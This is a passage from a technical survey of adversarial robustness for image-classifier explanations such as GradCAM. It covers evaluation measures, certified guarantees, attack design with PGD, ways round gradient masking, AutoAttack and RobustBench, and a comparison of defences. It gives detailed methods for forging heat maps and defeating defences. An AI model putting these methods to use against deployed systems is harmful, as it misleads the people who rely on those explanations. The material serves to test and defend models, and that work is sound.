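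The choice of measure can also change how real results rank. Hahnemann and colleagues compared a series of GradCAM maps with the square target. One map had a squared error of 0.03 and a structural similarity of 0.69, while another had a squared error of 0.04 and a structural similarity of 0.81. The first map is the better forgery by squared error and by correlation (0.90 against 0.83), but the second is better by structural similarity.

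Such disagreements between measures can change the ranking of defences. Ordinary adversarial training changed the clean explanations less than ATEX did by squared error (0.044 against 0.050) and by structural similarity, but ATEX stayed closer to the original by correlation (0.76 against 0.73). Hahnemann and colleagues recommend looking at several measures together, which is sensible as long as the benchmark has a main measure fixed in advance. Otherwise the inventor of a defence can pick whichever measure makes it look best.

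A tester who wants the worst case for a particular measure has to attack that measure. Hahnemann and colleagues optimise squared error, both in their attacks and in the search for the attacks' best settings. They also report correlation and structural similarity, but those scores show only how much damage an attack on squared error does by those measures. An attack aimed directly at structural similarity might do more.

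Top-$k$ overlap is awkward to attack because it stays constant until two features trade places across the cut-off, then jumps. It also ignores the order of the features above the cut-off, so the swap in the four-pixel example does not change the overlap when $k=2$. Noppel and Wressnegger warn that rank-based measures may lack the properties of a true distance that their theory requires. Overlap is still probably the most accurate of the four measures for people who read explanations as lists. It is less suitable for heat maps, since a one-pixel shift can change the top pixels without changing what a person sees.

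Some methods also give different explanations for the same input without any attack. Warnecke and colleagues ran LEMNA, which relies on random samples, twice on the same PDF file, and some of the most important features in one run had very little importance in the other. For such a method, a benchmark should measure the distance between explanations from repeated runs on the clean input and compare the vulnerability with that distance.

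### No correct explanation to compare with

Explanations, unlike image classifications, have no correct labels for a benchmark to compare them with. Hahnemann and colleagues point out that people have rarely annotated data with explanations and that researchers dispute whether a "ground-truth explanation" exists. A person can outline the dog in a picture, but the network may have recognised it by the leash. An explanation that highlights the leash is then correct, and training the model to match the outline would impose a human way of seeing on it.

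Agreement between explanation methods does not measure whether an explanation withstood an attack, because methods can disagree even without one. Warnecke and colleagues applied six methods, with no attacker involved, to the same predictions of a model that finds vulnerabilities in source code, and all six produced different top-ten features.

Hahnemann and colleagues use the original model's clean explanations as the reference, and say they do so for simplicity. This is practical, but retraining can change what a network relies on. If the original model recognised dogs by their leashes and the defended model recognises them by their own features, an accurate explanation has to change, and the explanation shift counts that change as damage. A low shift is good evidence that the explanations haven't collapsed into a constant, but a moderate shift could mean either that the explanations got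 worse or that they accurately reflect a better model.

One way to find out, similar to Heo and colleagues' test of their manipulated network, is to remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and see what happens to the prediction. Warnecke and colleagues call the result *descriptive accuracy*:

$$\mathrm{DA}_k(x)=f\big(x \text{ with its top } k \text{ features set to } 0\big)_c ,$$

where $c$ is the originally predicted class. If the explanation is right, the score for that class should fall quickly as $k$ grows. On a detector of malicious PDF files, the area under this curve was 0.206 for integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. For SHAP it was 0.565. Lower is better, so integrated gradients had found the features that mattered more reliably.

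A tester could run this check on the defended model with its own clean explanations. If the score falls as fast as it did for the original model when the tester removes features, the shift in explanations probably reflects a real change in the model. Constant explanations would do badly because they don't rank the features, so the tester would have to remove features at random. The same check on attacked inputs can show whether a changed explanation is false or whether the model's prediction now depends on other features.

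The check can mislead, because an input with its main features set to zero may be unlike anything the model saw in training. A manipulated model can also behave differently on such artificial inputs, as Slack and colleagues' classifier did. The check is therefore more trustworthy for attacks that change only the input than for attacks by someone who built the model.

### What certified guarantees cover

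A *certified guarantee* is stronger evidence than a failed attack. It is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the explanation by more than a stated amount.

One approach uses the linear pieces of a network. The gradient is constant inside each piece, so a gradient explanation can't change within a neighbourhood of the input that fits inside one piece. For $\max(a,b)$ at $a=1.00$ and $b=0.99$, the nearest boundary is 0.007 away in a straight line, so the guarantee holds up to that radius. According to Noppel and Wressnegger, the guarantee covers only plain gradient explanations. GradCAM also depends on the activation maps, which can change within a linear piece.

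*Randomized smoothing*, a more flexible method, adds random noise to the input many times and combines the results. Researchers can then calculate a statistical bound on how much a small change to the input could affect the combined result. An early version guaranteed, with high probability, a minimum overlap between the top features before and after an attack. In 2024, Noppel and Wressnegger listed extending such guarantees to other explanation methods as an open question.

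A year later, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, presented a technique that works with any explanation method that scores pixels, without access to that method's inner workings. The technique simplifies and smooths the heat map, then certifies the importance of each pixel separately. They tested it with 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet models.

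Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, criticise earlier guarantees for relying on heavily smoothed classifiers, which lose accuracy, and for often being very conservative. They propose a weaker, probabilistic guarantee called *soft stability*, which works with any explanation method. They report that mild smoothing gives a better balance between accuracy and stability.

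A certificate applies only to the smoothed explanation, so it guarantees nothing to a user who sees the ordinary one. It also covers only changes of the stated kind and size. Anani and colleagues limit the straight-line ($\ell_2$) distance between two pictures, whereas Hahnemann and colleagues let the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. For their pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, such an attacker can move a straight-line distance of 1.74 when colour values are scaled from 0 to 1, so a certificate with a radius of 0.5 would not cover most of the changes she could make. Certificates for changed inputs also offer no protection against somebody who tampers with the model.

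A certificate does not show that an explanation is right, either. An explanation that is the same for every input would get a certificate with an unlimited radius. Anani and colleagues therefore also measure how well certified explanations locate the relevant object and how faithful they are to the model.

Together, attacks and certificates can narrow down the true robustness of an explanation. If an attack succeeds with changes of 4 levels per colour value and a certificate rules out success with changes of 1 level, the smallest successful change lies between the two. When no certificate is available, as with ordinary GradCAM, the tester has only the attack, and a weak attack makes any explanation look robust.

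## Making sure the test attack is strong enough

A defence's score is only an upper bound on its robustness, because a stronger attack could lower it. For predictions, the true robust accuracy is

$$R=\mathbb E\Big[\min_{\tilde x:\ d(x,\tilde x)\le\epsilon}\mathbf 1\{F(\tilde x)=y\}\Big],$$

where $y$ is the correct label and the indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the model still gives it. The minimum covers every change the attacker may make. A real attack tries only some of them, so on the same test pictures it can overstate $R$ but never understate it. Explanations work the same way, since a better attack might have brought them closer to the target.

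Adding a weaker attack can improve a test. Suppose one attack fools a model on 400 of 1,000 pictures, giving a robust accuracy of 60%. A second attack fools it on only 350, but 150 of those are pictures the first attack missed. If a picture counts as safe only when both attacks fail on it, the robust accuracy falls to 45%.

### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks that change the input use *projected gradient descent* (PGD). The attacker writes down a loss $\mathcal L$, a number that is low when she has what she wants, and repeats these steps:

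1. Run the model on the current picture and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient, which shows for every colour value whether raising it would increase or decrease the loss.
3. Move every value by a small fixed amount $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Move any value that has left the permitted range back to the edge of the range.

As a formula,

$$x^{(i+1)}=\mathrm{proj}_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{(i)}-\eta\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{x^{(i)}}\mathcal L\big)\Big).$$

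For example, a pixel might start at 100 on the scale of 0 to 255, with a limit of 8 on the total change and a step size of 2. If the gradient keeps pointing towards a darker pixel, the value goes to 98, 96, 94 and 92. The next update would take it to 90, so step 4 returns it to 92. The attack is greedy and can get stuck at a point that is better than its neighbours but far from the best.

Baniecki and Biecek describe the first attack on explanations, by Ghorbani and colleagues, as repeated steps of this kind. Hahnemann and colleagues use PGD for every attack in their study.

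### Two goals in one loss

An attacker who wants to control both the prediction and the explanation needs a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal L=(1-\gamma)\,\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}+\gamma\,\mathcal L_{\text{expl}} .$$

The weight $\gamma$ sets the balance between the loss terms. If the attacker wants a particular heat map, $\mathcal L_{\text{expl}}$ is the distance to that map. If she wants the heat map to stay the same, $\mathcal L_{\text{expl}}$ is the distance to the original map. If she wants any different map, $\mathcal L_{\text{expl}}$ is the negative of the distance to the original.

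The prediction part usually relies on *cross-entropy*, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to a class. The obvious way to cause a wrong prediction is to make the cross-entropy of the correct class as large as possible. Hahnemann and colleagues compared this with choosing a wrong class and making its cross-entropy as small as possible. They chose the wrong class either at random or by taking the one the model considered most likely. They tried 1,000 combinations of $\gamma$ and $\eta$ for each strategy and attacked three undefended models:

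| Attacker's goal | Measure | Obvious loss | Random wrong class | Most likely wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction, same explanation | Robust accuracy | 0.628 | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| Wrong prediction, chosen explanation | Robust accuracy | 0.127 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| | Fooling rate | 0.226 | 0.976 | 0.993 |
| Wrong prediction, any different explanation | Robust accuracy | 0.104 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
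| | Vulnerability | 0.215 | 0.345 | 0.339 |

With the obvious loss, an undefended model appears to withstand 62.8% of the explanation-preserving attacks. None of the defences in the study reached 40% against the better version of this attack. A benchmark that used the obvious loss could therefore have made a useless defence look more robust than any of those defences really was.

The obvious loss fails because cross-entropy has no upper limit. Suppose the attack has already made the prediction wrong by pushing the probability of the correct class down to 1%. Pushing it further, to 0.01%, raises the cross-entropy from 4.6 to 9.2, although the attacker gains nothing. The distance between two heat maps can't exceed 1 when their values lie between 0 and 1. PGD therefore keeps lowering the probability of the correct class and makes little progress on the heat map. Raising $\gamma$ puts more weight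 on the heat map, but if it is too high the attack no longer changes the prediction.

Aiming at a wrong class avoids this. Once that class has a probability of 99%, its cross-entropy is only 0.01 above the minimum of zero. The prediction term can then hardly improve, so further PGD steps mainly change the heat map. The most likely wrong class probably works best because it takes the smallest change to reach, which leaves more of the permitted change for altering the explanation.

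Even with this loss, the explanation and the prediction need very unequal weights. For the attack with a chosen explanation, the best $\gamma$ was 0.989, which gives the explanation about 90 times the weight of the prediction.

The separate scores also don't show how often the attacker achieved both goals on the same picture. With the obvious loss, 87.3% of the pictures had a wrong prediction and 22.6% had a forged explanation, so anywhere from 9.9% to 22.6% could have had both. A benchmark for attacks with two goals should report this joint success rate.

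### How long to run the attack

An attack that stops too early also makes a defence look good. Hahnemann and colleagues ran between 5 and 500 steps of the attack that targets a chosen explanation. The attack changed the predictions early, but the explanations kept getting closer to the target for at least 200 steps, so anyone watching only the accuracy would have stopped far too soon. The researchers used 200 steps for the attacks during training and 500 for the final test.

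Part of the reason may be the small step size. The best value for this attack was 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a quarter of one colour level, so a pixel needs 32 steps to reach the limit of 8 levels. During training, their prediction-only attack used steps of 2 levels and needed only four.

They report this check for only one kind of attack. A benchmark should repeat it for every kind of attack and every defended model, because a defence can slow an attack down without stopping it.

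### Signs of weak attacks on the defended models

In Hahnemann and colleagues' results, an attack that had to change the prediction while keeping the heat map the same succeeded more often than one that only had to change the prediction. The prediction-only attack has the easier task, so it should succeed at least as often. On models given ordinary adversarial training with PGD, robust accuracy was 45.5% under the prediction-only attack and 35.0% under the explanation-preserving attack. On undefended models, it was 4.9% and 0.0%, respectively.

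The 45.5% is therefore too high. The explanation-preserving attack has the same limit of 8 levels, so the true robust accuracy of these models is at most 35.0%. One possible cause is that the prediction-only attack did not target the most likely wrong class.

The attacks on explanations showed a similar problem. One attack was designed to cause a wrong prediction while changing the heat map as much as possible. On the undefended models, it produced a vulnerability of 0.337, compared with 0.061 for the attack that ignored the heat map. On the adversarially trained models, however, it produced only 0.023, compared with 0.035 for the attack that ignored the heat map. The same thing happened with two other forms of adversarial training, TRADES and MART. An attack designed to change the heat map should change it more than one that ignores it, so the figure of 0.023 probably makes these defences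 look better than they are.

Hahnemann and colleagues tuned $\gamma$ and $\eta$ separately for each defended model, which many evaluations don't do. But they tried only 100 combinations for each, compared with 1,000 for the undefended models, and always used the same algorithm and losses. A loss chosen for its success on undefended models probably works less well on defended ones.

### Hidden gradients

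Researchers studying image classifiers learned some of these lessons years earlier. PGD relies on the gradient, so a defence can stop it by making the gradient useless, even if the model is as easy to fool as before. Researchers call this *gradient masking* or *obfuscated gradients*.

Suppose a model has a single input $x$, and a defence rounds it to the nearest tenth before it reaches the model. The model outputs "dog" if the rounded value is below 0.45. At $x=0.43$, the rounded value is 0.4 and the model correctly outputs "dog". Moving $x$ slightly doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move. But at $x=0.46$, the rounded value is 0.5 and the output is wrong. An attacker who tried a few values by hand would find this error.

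She can also repair the gradient. She runs the real defence to get the model's answer, but computes the gradient as if rounding left its input unchanged. This gradient shows that increasing $x$ will help, and three steps of 0.01 are enough. The technique is called *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA).

Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 how common the problem was. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, a review of robustness testing with accompanying software, credits them with getting past seven defences from a single machine-learning conference. Talluri also cites evidence that the problem persists. Work from 2025 found gradient masking in TRADES under some training settings, and other work examined defences that clean a picture with a randomised image generator before classifying it. Those defences failed once the attacker computed the gradients correctly and averaged over enough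 random draws.

An explanation's gradient can be useless to an attack even when nobody designed it that way. In the earlier example of $\max(a,b)$ at $a=1.00$ and $b=0.99$, a plain gradient explanation gives $a$ all the credit until $b$ exceeds it, so the gradient of the explanation is zero. PGD would never leave the starting point, and the tester would record perfect robustness even though a small change to the input flips the explanation.

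The usual remedy is to smooth the network while computing the attack. The attacker replaces the function that sets negative numbers to zero with a curve that has no corner,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\tfrac1\beta\ln\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big).$$

If we write $\max(a,b)$ as $b+\max(0,a-b)$ and smooth it with $\beta=8$, the explanation at the same point gives 0.52 of the credit to $a$ and 0.48 to $b$. The explanation now changes gradually, so the attacker can see that lowering $a$ and raising $b$ shifts the credit. She then checks the result on the original network. This problem affects GradCAM less because GradCAM also depends on the activation maps.

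### Adaptive attacks

An *adaptive attack* is one designed and tuned against the particular defence under test. Hidden gradients are one reason to require one, but a defence can defeat a standard attack in many other ways. Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 that better adaptive attacks could break even defences whose inventors had tried adaptive attacks themselves. The inventors were probably honest, but people who have spent months on a defence tend to stop looking for stronger attacks once their own fail.

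Baniecki and Biecek describe an attack that forged the heat map of one explanation method but changed the average of the heat maps from three other methods much less. They present this averaging as a simple defence, and note that the attacker had targeted only a single method. An adaptive attacker would put the average into $\mathcal L_{\text{expl}}$ and run PGD on that. The average might still be harder to forge, but the experiment didn't test this.

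Adaptive attacks take a lot of computing time and are hard to compare. Hahnemann and colleagues needed 435 separate searches to tune two settings, and these searches took up most of their study's computing time. A real adaptive attack also depends on the skill of whoever designs it. If one team spends a month attacking one defence and another team spends an afternoon attacking a different one, the difference in scores may reflect effort rather than the quality of the defences.

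### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, tries to get most of the benefit with a fixed test. It combines four attacks and needs no tuning by the user. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them:

| Attack | How it works |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | PGD that adjusts its own step size |
| Targeted Auto-PGD | The same, but aimed at particular wrong classes and with a different loss |
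| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that leads to a particular wrong class |
| Square Attack | Changes random square patches and keeps those that help, without using gradients |

The different loss in the targeted version deals with another way of hiding gradients. Suppose a model gives three classes raw scores of 3, 1 and 0, so the correct class has a probability of 84%. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes none of the model's answers, but the probability becomes so close to 100% that a computer rounds it to exactly that. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then zero. In its basic form, the replacement is

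$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. It equals −2/3 both before and after the multiplication, so the trick has no effect on it. The Square Attack covers cases in which every gradient is useless.

Talluri reports that Croce and Hein reran more than 50 published defences and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. An early RobustBench leaderboard, from late 2020, lists four published defences with robust accuracies between 0.00% and 1.35%, compared with 0.00% for a model with no defence.

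### RobustBench as a model for other benchmarks

RobustBench is a public leaderboard built around AutoAttack. It is the closest thing to a working standard that a benchmark for explanation attacks could copy. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) aimed to estimate robustness as accurately as possible with a reasonable amount of computation. The defended models are public, so anyone can try a new attack on them.

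Since a fixed attack can't reliably test every defence, RobustBench restricts which models it accepts. According to its documentation, a model must generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output every time for the same input, and not solve an optimisation problem for each input. Defences that break these rules often only make gradient-based attacks harder.

The rules would suit explanation methods poorly. GradCAM satisfies all three, but plain gradient explanations of piecewise linear networks fail the first, SmoothGrad averages over random noise, and LIME draws random samples and fits a formula for each input. A benchmark that copied the rules would exclude some of the best-known explanation methods, while dropping them would require a separate attack for each kind of method.

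RobustBench also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks and lists the best known robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack score. The case of MeanSparse shows why this matters. MeanSparse adds an extra processing step to an already trained model. On the main leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, RobustBench gives these figures:

| Model | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|
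| Original model | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| With MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |

When tested with AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse improves the model by 1.6 percentage points. An attack that combined Auto-PGD with BPDA, to get a usable gradient through the added step, removed the whole improvement. RobustBench shows the same reversal on another of its leaderboards, where the score with MeanSparse falls from 44.78% to 42.25%, below the original model's 42.66%. There is no longer any evidence that MeanSparse helps, but this doesn't prove that it does harm, since a better attack might lower the original model's score too.

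People still quote robust accuracy from the wrong leaderboard column. For example, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of all 186 defended models on four RobustBench leaderboards, reports MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, with a robust accuracy of 75.28%.

### RobustBench in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) describes it as RobustBench's standard tool. But the RobustBench leaderboard seems to be growing slowly. None of the CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's study is newer than 2024, and in September 2025 the *robustbench* entry on Ecosyste.ms, a software index, showed that the code had last changed in March.

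Bunzel's main complaint is that papers on defences rarely say how accurate a comparable undefended model would be, so their robustness scores, even when correct, don't show how much the defence reduces accuracy. On the largest leaderboard, the defended models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean pictures than undefended models of the same or a similar design.

Other criticisms concern the attacks themselves. Talluri describes *imbalanced gradients*, in which one part of a loss dominates and misdirects the attack, and reports that an attack designed for this case beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. This resembles the problem with the obvious two-part loss, but it can evidently occur even when the attacker cares only about the prediction. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which tests attacks instead of defences, warns against using ready-made attack code without checking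 it. Two implementations of the same attack can differ in strength, just as two implementations of PPO-Lagrangian differed in safety.

Results also depend on the choice of threat model. Talluri cites a benchmark of 16 models and nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, in which worst-case accuracy over all the attacks was below random guessing. A model that resists small changes to every pixel may have no resistance to a rotation or a change of colour. RobustBench doesn't claim that "robust accuracy" covers every kind of attack, but a reader who sees the term in a table might assume it does.

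An older objection, from *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), is that changes of 8 levels are unrealistically large because even simple detectors catch nearly all of AutoAttack's pictures. This is a fair point about systems with a detector, but AutoAttack doesn't try to avoid detection, whereas an adaptive attacker would include the detector in her loss function. The objection also applies to tests of explanations that use the same limit, including those by Hahnemann and colleagues, whose forged pictures would be worth running through a detector.

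### A reviewer's checklist

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* summarises Carlini and colleagues' 2019 advice to use several different adaptive attacks and verify that they have converged. Most failures leave signs that a reviewer can often find in the published numbers.

One useful check is to raise the limit on pixel changes until any working attack must succeed. If every pixel may change by 128 levels, the attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey. No classifier can then get more than 10% right on ten equally common classes. If the measured accuracy is higher, the attack is failing for reasons unrelated to the classifier's robustness.

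| Check | Sign that the attack was too weak |
|---|---|
| Attack an undefended model | The model keeps much of its accuracy, or its explanations hardly change |
| Raise the limit on changes | The attack succeeds less often, or accuracy stays above chance at 128 levels |
| Run more steps | Accuracy has settled but the explanation scores are still moving |
| Compare easy and hard goals | An attack with an additional goal succeeds more often than one without it |
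| Compare with an attack that ignores explanations | It changes the explanations more than the attack meant to change them |
| Inspect the gradients | They are zero for many pictures, and the attacked pictures are identical to the originals |
| Try random noise and an attack without gradients | Either one succeeds on pictures where PGD fails |
| Attack every part of the defence | The score drops when the attacker replaces an added step with a smooth substitute |
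| Repeat the test with new random draws | The score varies, or drops when the attacker averages over more draws |
| Tune the attack for each defence | All defences faced the same settings, or the best settings lie at the edge of the range tried |
| Combine the attacks picture by picture | The combined score is well below that of the best single attack |

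## Comparing defences on equal terms

A comparison of defences can be unfair even if every attack is strong, because one defence may have had more training or better settings than another. In their 2026 working paper, Hahnemann and colleagues tested nine defences of GradCAM against six kinds of attack. They concluded that ordinary adversarial training, which does not take explanations into account, protects them better than methods designed to do so. How far that conclusion holds depends on how each defence works and how they trained it.

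### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is a nested optimisation. The attacker looks for the altered picture with the highest loss, and the developer looks for weights $\theta$ that keep even that loss low:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E\Big[\max_{\tilde x:\ d(x,\tilde x)\le\epsilon}\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),y\big)\Big],$$

where CE is the cross-entropy of the correct label $y$. In practice, the developer repeats these steps:

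1. Take a batch of training pictures.
2. Attack each picture with PGD, using the model's current weights.
3. Adjust the weights so that the model gives the attacked pictures their correct labels.

Each round needs new attacks because the old ones no longer fit the new weights.

This basic form is called PGD-AT. TRADES instead trains the model to label clean pictures and adds a penalty when an attack changes the predicted probabilities. MART trains the model on attacked pictures and uses a similar penalty, but multiplies it by one minus the probability of the correct class on the clean picture. This weight is 0.8 for a picture that the model gets wrong with a 20% probability for the correct class, and 0.05 when that probability is 95%.

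### Adding the explanation to the loss

Explanation-aware adversarial training attacks the explanation in step 2 and penalises bad explanations in step 3. An early version in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) made heat maps for handwritten digits more stable with little effect on accuracy. Hahnemann and colleagues built three extensions, and adapted the older method RAR to GradCAM:

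| Method | Distances it penalises, in addition to the ordinary loss |
|---|---|
| X-PGD-AT | From the attacked explanation to the original model's clean explanation |
| X-TRADES | From the clean explanation to the original model's, and from the clean to the attacked explanation |
| X-MART | The distance in X-PGD-AT, and a weighted distance from the clean to the attacked explanation |
| RAR | From the clean to the attacked explanation |

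The weight in X-MART is one minus the distance between the current and the original clean explanation. It therefore falls as the explanation moves away from the original, which reverses MART's idea of concentrating on the pictures that the model gets wrong. The weight also has little effect, because its average was above 0.9 for all the X-MART models, whose average distances were below 0.1.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, developed RAR for integrated gradients. They applied the method to the loss along the path from a clean picture $x$ to an attacked one, so that each pixel gets a share of the change in loss. The shares add up exactly:

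$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x,\tilde x)=\ell(\tilde x)-\ell(x).$$

The sum of the pixels' shares equals the attacked loss minus the clean loss $\ell(x)$. Adding the largest possible sum to $\ell(x)$ therefore gives the largest attacked loss, which is the objective of ordinary adversarial training. RAR instead penalises the sum of the shares' absolute values. If an attack gives one pixel a share of +5 and another a share of −5, the loss doesn't change, so ordinary adversarial training adds no penalty, but RAR's penalty is 10.

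The derivation gives reason to expect that ordinary adversarial training protects explanations to some extent and that RAR does better. Chen and colleagues proved that the two objectives are the same for a single-layer network.

But RAR is harder to train. A gradient-based explanation already contains derivatives, so adjusting it requires second derivatives, which can be numerically unstable in deep networks. Chen and colleagues report that at the end of training on MNIST's handwritten digits, the ordinary loss was about 1 while the explanation penalty was still between 10 and 20.

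A model's explanations may also be stable even when it relies on the wrong features. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) argues that existing methods don't guarantee that a model uses the right features, and adds a term that aligns the model's explanations with predefined annotations. This addresses a different problem from forgery, and the developer has to trust the annotations.

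### ATEX and CRC

ATEX and CRC also train on altered pictures but don't search for the worst alteration. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, designed ATEX to avoid second derivatives. It starts from a trained model and trains a new one as follows:

1. Compute the gradient explanation of a picture, averaged over noisy copies.
2. Move the picture a random distance along the direction of that explanation.
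3. From there, move it a random distance at right angles to the explanation.
4. Train the new model to give the picture from step 3 the output that the old model gave the picture from step 2.

Suppose a picture has two pixels with values (1, 1), and the explanation is (1, 0), so only the first pixel matters. Step 2 might produce (1.1, 1) and step 3 (1.1, 1.05). If the new model has to give both the same output, it can't start relying on the second pixel, and the explanation stays the same. But a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and so 3,071 independent directions at right angles to the explanation. Random moves are unlikely to include the worst direction.

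CRC, which Joo and colleagues proposed in 2023, compares the explanations of a clean picture and a randomly altered copy, and penalises differences in both direction and size. Each round of training takes much less computation than with explanation-aware attacks, but random alterations have the same weakness here as in ATEX.

### Smoothing and averaging

A gradient explanation changes quickly where the model's output curves sharply. For a small change $\Delta x$ and a smooth model,

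$$\nabla f(x+\Delta x)-\nabla f(x)\approx H\,\Delta x ,$$

where the matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives. If the curvature in some direction is 5, a move of 0.03 in that direction changes the gradient by about 0.15. Defences can therefore reduce the curvature, either with a penalty during training or by replacing the network's sharp-cornered activation functions with softplus curves.

Tang and colleagues doubt that softplus is enough, because Ghorbani and colleagues used it in their attack experiments and still manipulated the explanations easily. The strength of this objection depends on how smooth the softplus is, since a steep one bends almost as sharply as the function it replaces.

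Averaging over noise, as SmoothGrad does, leaves the model unchanged. In the earlier example of $\max(a,b)$, swapping 1.00 and 0.99 moved all the credit from $a$ to $b$. If we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both inputs and average the results, $a$ gets about 53% of the credit before the swap and 47% after. But each explanation requires many gradient computations (Tang and colleagues used 100 noisy copies). The average also describes a neighbourhood of the input instead of the input itself.

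A defender can also combine several explanation methods, or choose one at random. Hahnemann and colleagues count at least 150 methods, so an attacker may not know which one to fool. If she can fool only one of five and the defender secretly picks one at random, she succeeds a fifth of the time. She succeeds more often if one altered picture fools several methods, so a test of this defence has to attack all of them together.

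None of this helps much if the attacker trains the model, because she won't add a defence against herself. For LIME and SHAP, Baniecki and Biecek describe defences that the auditor can apply instead. One removes abnormal inputs from the altered copies that the explanation method generates, which makes it harder for a classifier like Slack and colleagues' to recognise an audit. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) proposes a defence against backdoors that manipulate GradCAM, and gives examples where it restores both the predictions and the heat maps. The 2026 comparison covers only attackers who change the input.

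### The 2026 comparison

Hahnemann and colleagues trained three small ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-10, each with a clean accuracy of at least 91.57%. They applied every defence to all three networks and averaged the results. For the explanation-aware methods, they trained a separate set of models against each kind of attack. They then retuned every attack for every defended model.

The table shows results for four attack goals. Attacks that aim for a chosen explanation use the square as their target. Where a defence has several sets of models, each result comes from the models trained against the attack being tested, and the first column gives the range of clean accuracies. All values are percentages.

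| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, prediction-only | Robust accuracy, explanation-preserving | Fooling rate, prediction-preserving | Robust accuracy, dual | Fooling rate, dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| PGD-AT | 76.1 | 45.5 | 35.0 | 0.3 | 35.1 | 0.1 |
| TRADES | 79.8 | 41.2 | 31.2 | 0.3 | 31.5 | 0.0 |
| MART | 74.6 | 49.1 | 38.0 | 0.1 | 38.0 | 0.1 |
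| X-PGD-AT | 69.6–77.8 | 41.0 | 36.7 | 99.9 | 26.0 | 0.5 |
| X-TRADES | 78.3–88.1 | 32.8 | 31.8 | 0.2 | 29.2 | 0.0 |
| X-MART | 70.2–83.6 | 47.5 | 38.2 | 69.2 | 29.5 | 0.0 |
| RAR | 69.6–87.1 | 40.9 | 34.3 | 98.3 | 28.5 | 0.0 |
| ATEX | 87.8 | 10.6 | 2.6 | 30.8 | 3.7 | 22.2 |
| CRC | 77.2 | 9.9 | 1.3 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 31.1 |

All forms of adversarial training raised robust accuracy against prediction-only attacks to between 33% and 49%. Hahnemann and colleagues write that robust accuracy was 0% without a defence and below 10% with ATEX or CRC, but their detailed results show 4.9% without a defence and 10.6% with ATEX. These differences don't affect the ranking.

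The ordinary methods protected explanations much better than predictions. Under the dual attack, PGD-AT's models misclassified about 65% of the pictures, but the attacker forged the heat map for only 0.1%. An analyst would therefore see a wrong label with a heat map far from the one the attacker wanted.

When the attacker tried to change the explanation in any way while keeping the prediction the same, the average change was 0.329 without a defence and 0.017 to 0.023 for the ordinary methods. It was 0.303 for X-PGD-AT and 0.294 for RAR, even though both had trained against this attack. ATEX reduced it to 0.098 and CRC to 0.175.

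Hahnemann and colleagues put the loss of clean accuracy at 5 to 22 percentage points, though their detailed results range from 3.8 points for one version of X-TRADES to 22.3 for one version of X-PGD-AT. Ordinary adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 12 to 17 points. With PGD-AT, a user who is never attacked gets about 158 more wrong answers per 1,000 pictures, which is a large loss of accuracy for protecting a heat map.

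Hahnemann and colleagues leave open why ordinary adversarial training protects explanations so well. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) finds that adversarial training with small changes acts partly as a penalty on the average size of the input gradients, which leads to gradient maps with fewer highlighted pixels. This can't be the full explanation, because GradCAM uses gradients with respect to the network's last activation maps, not its input.

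### Training against the wrong attack

A defender usually doesn't know what the attacker wants. Hahnemann and colleagues therefore tested models trained against one goal on attacks with another. The results for X-PGD-AT are typical of the methods that learn labels from attacked pictures:

| Trained against | Fooling rate, prediction-preserving | Fooling rate, dual | Robust accuracy, dual |
|---|---|---|---|
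| Prediction-only | 0.2% | 0.1% | 28.1% |
| Explanation-preserving | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.8% |
| Prediction-preserving, square | 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Prediction-preserving, any change | 99.2% | 97.3% | 0.1% |
| Dual, square | 1.3% | 0.5% | 26.0% |
| Dual, any change | 1.6% | 0.5% | 27.6% |

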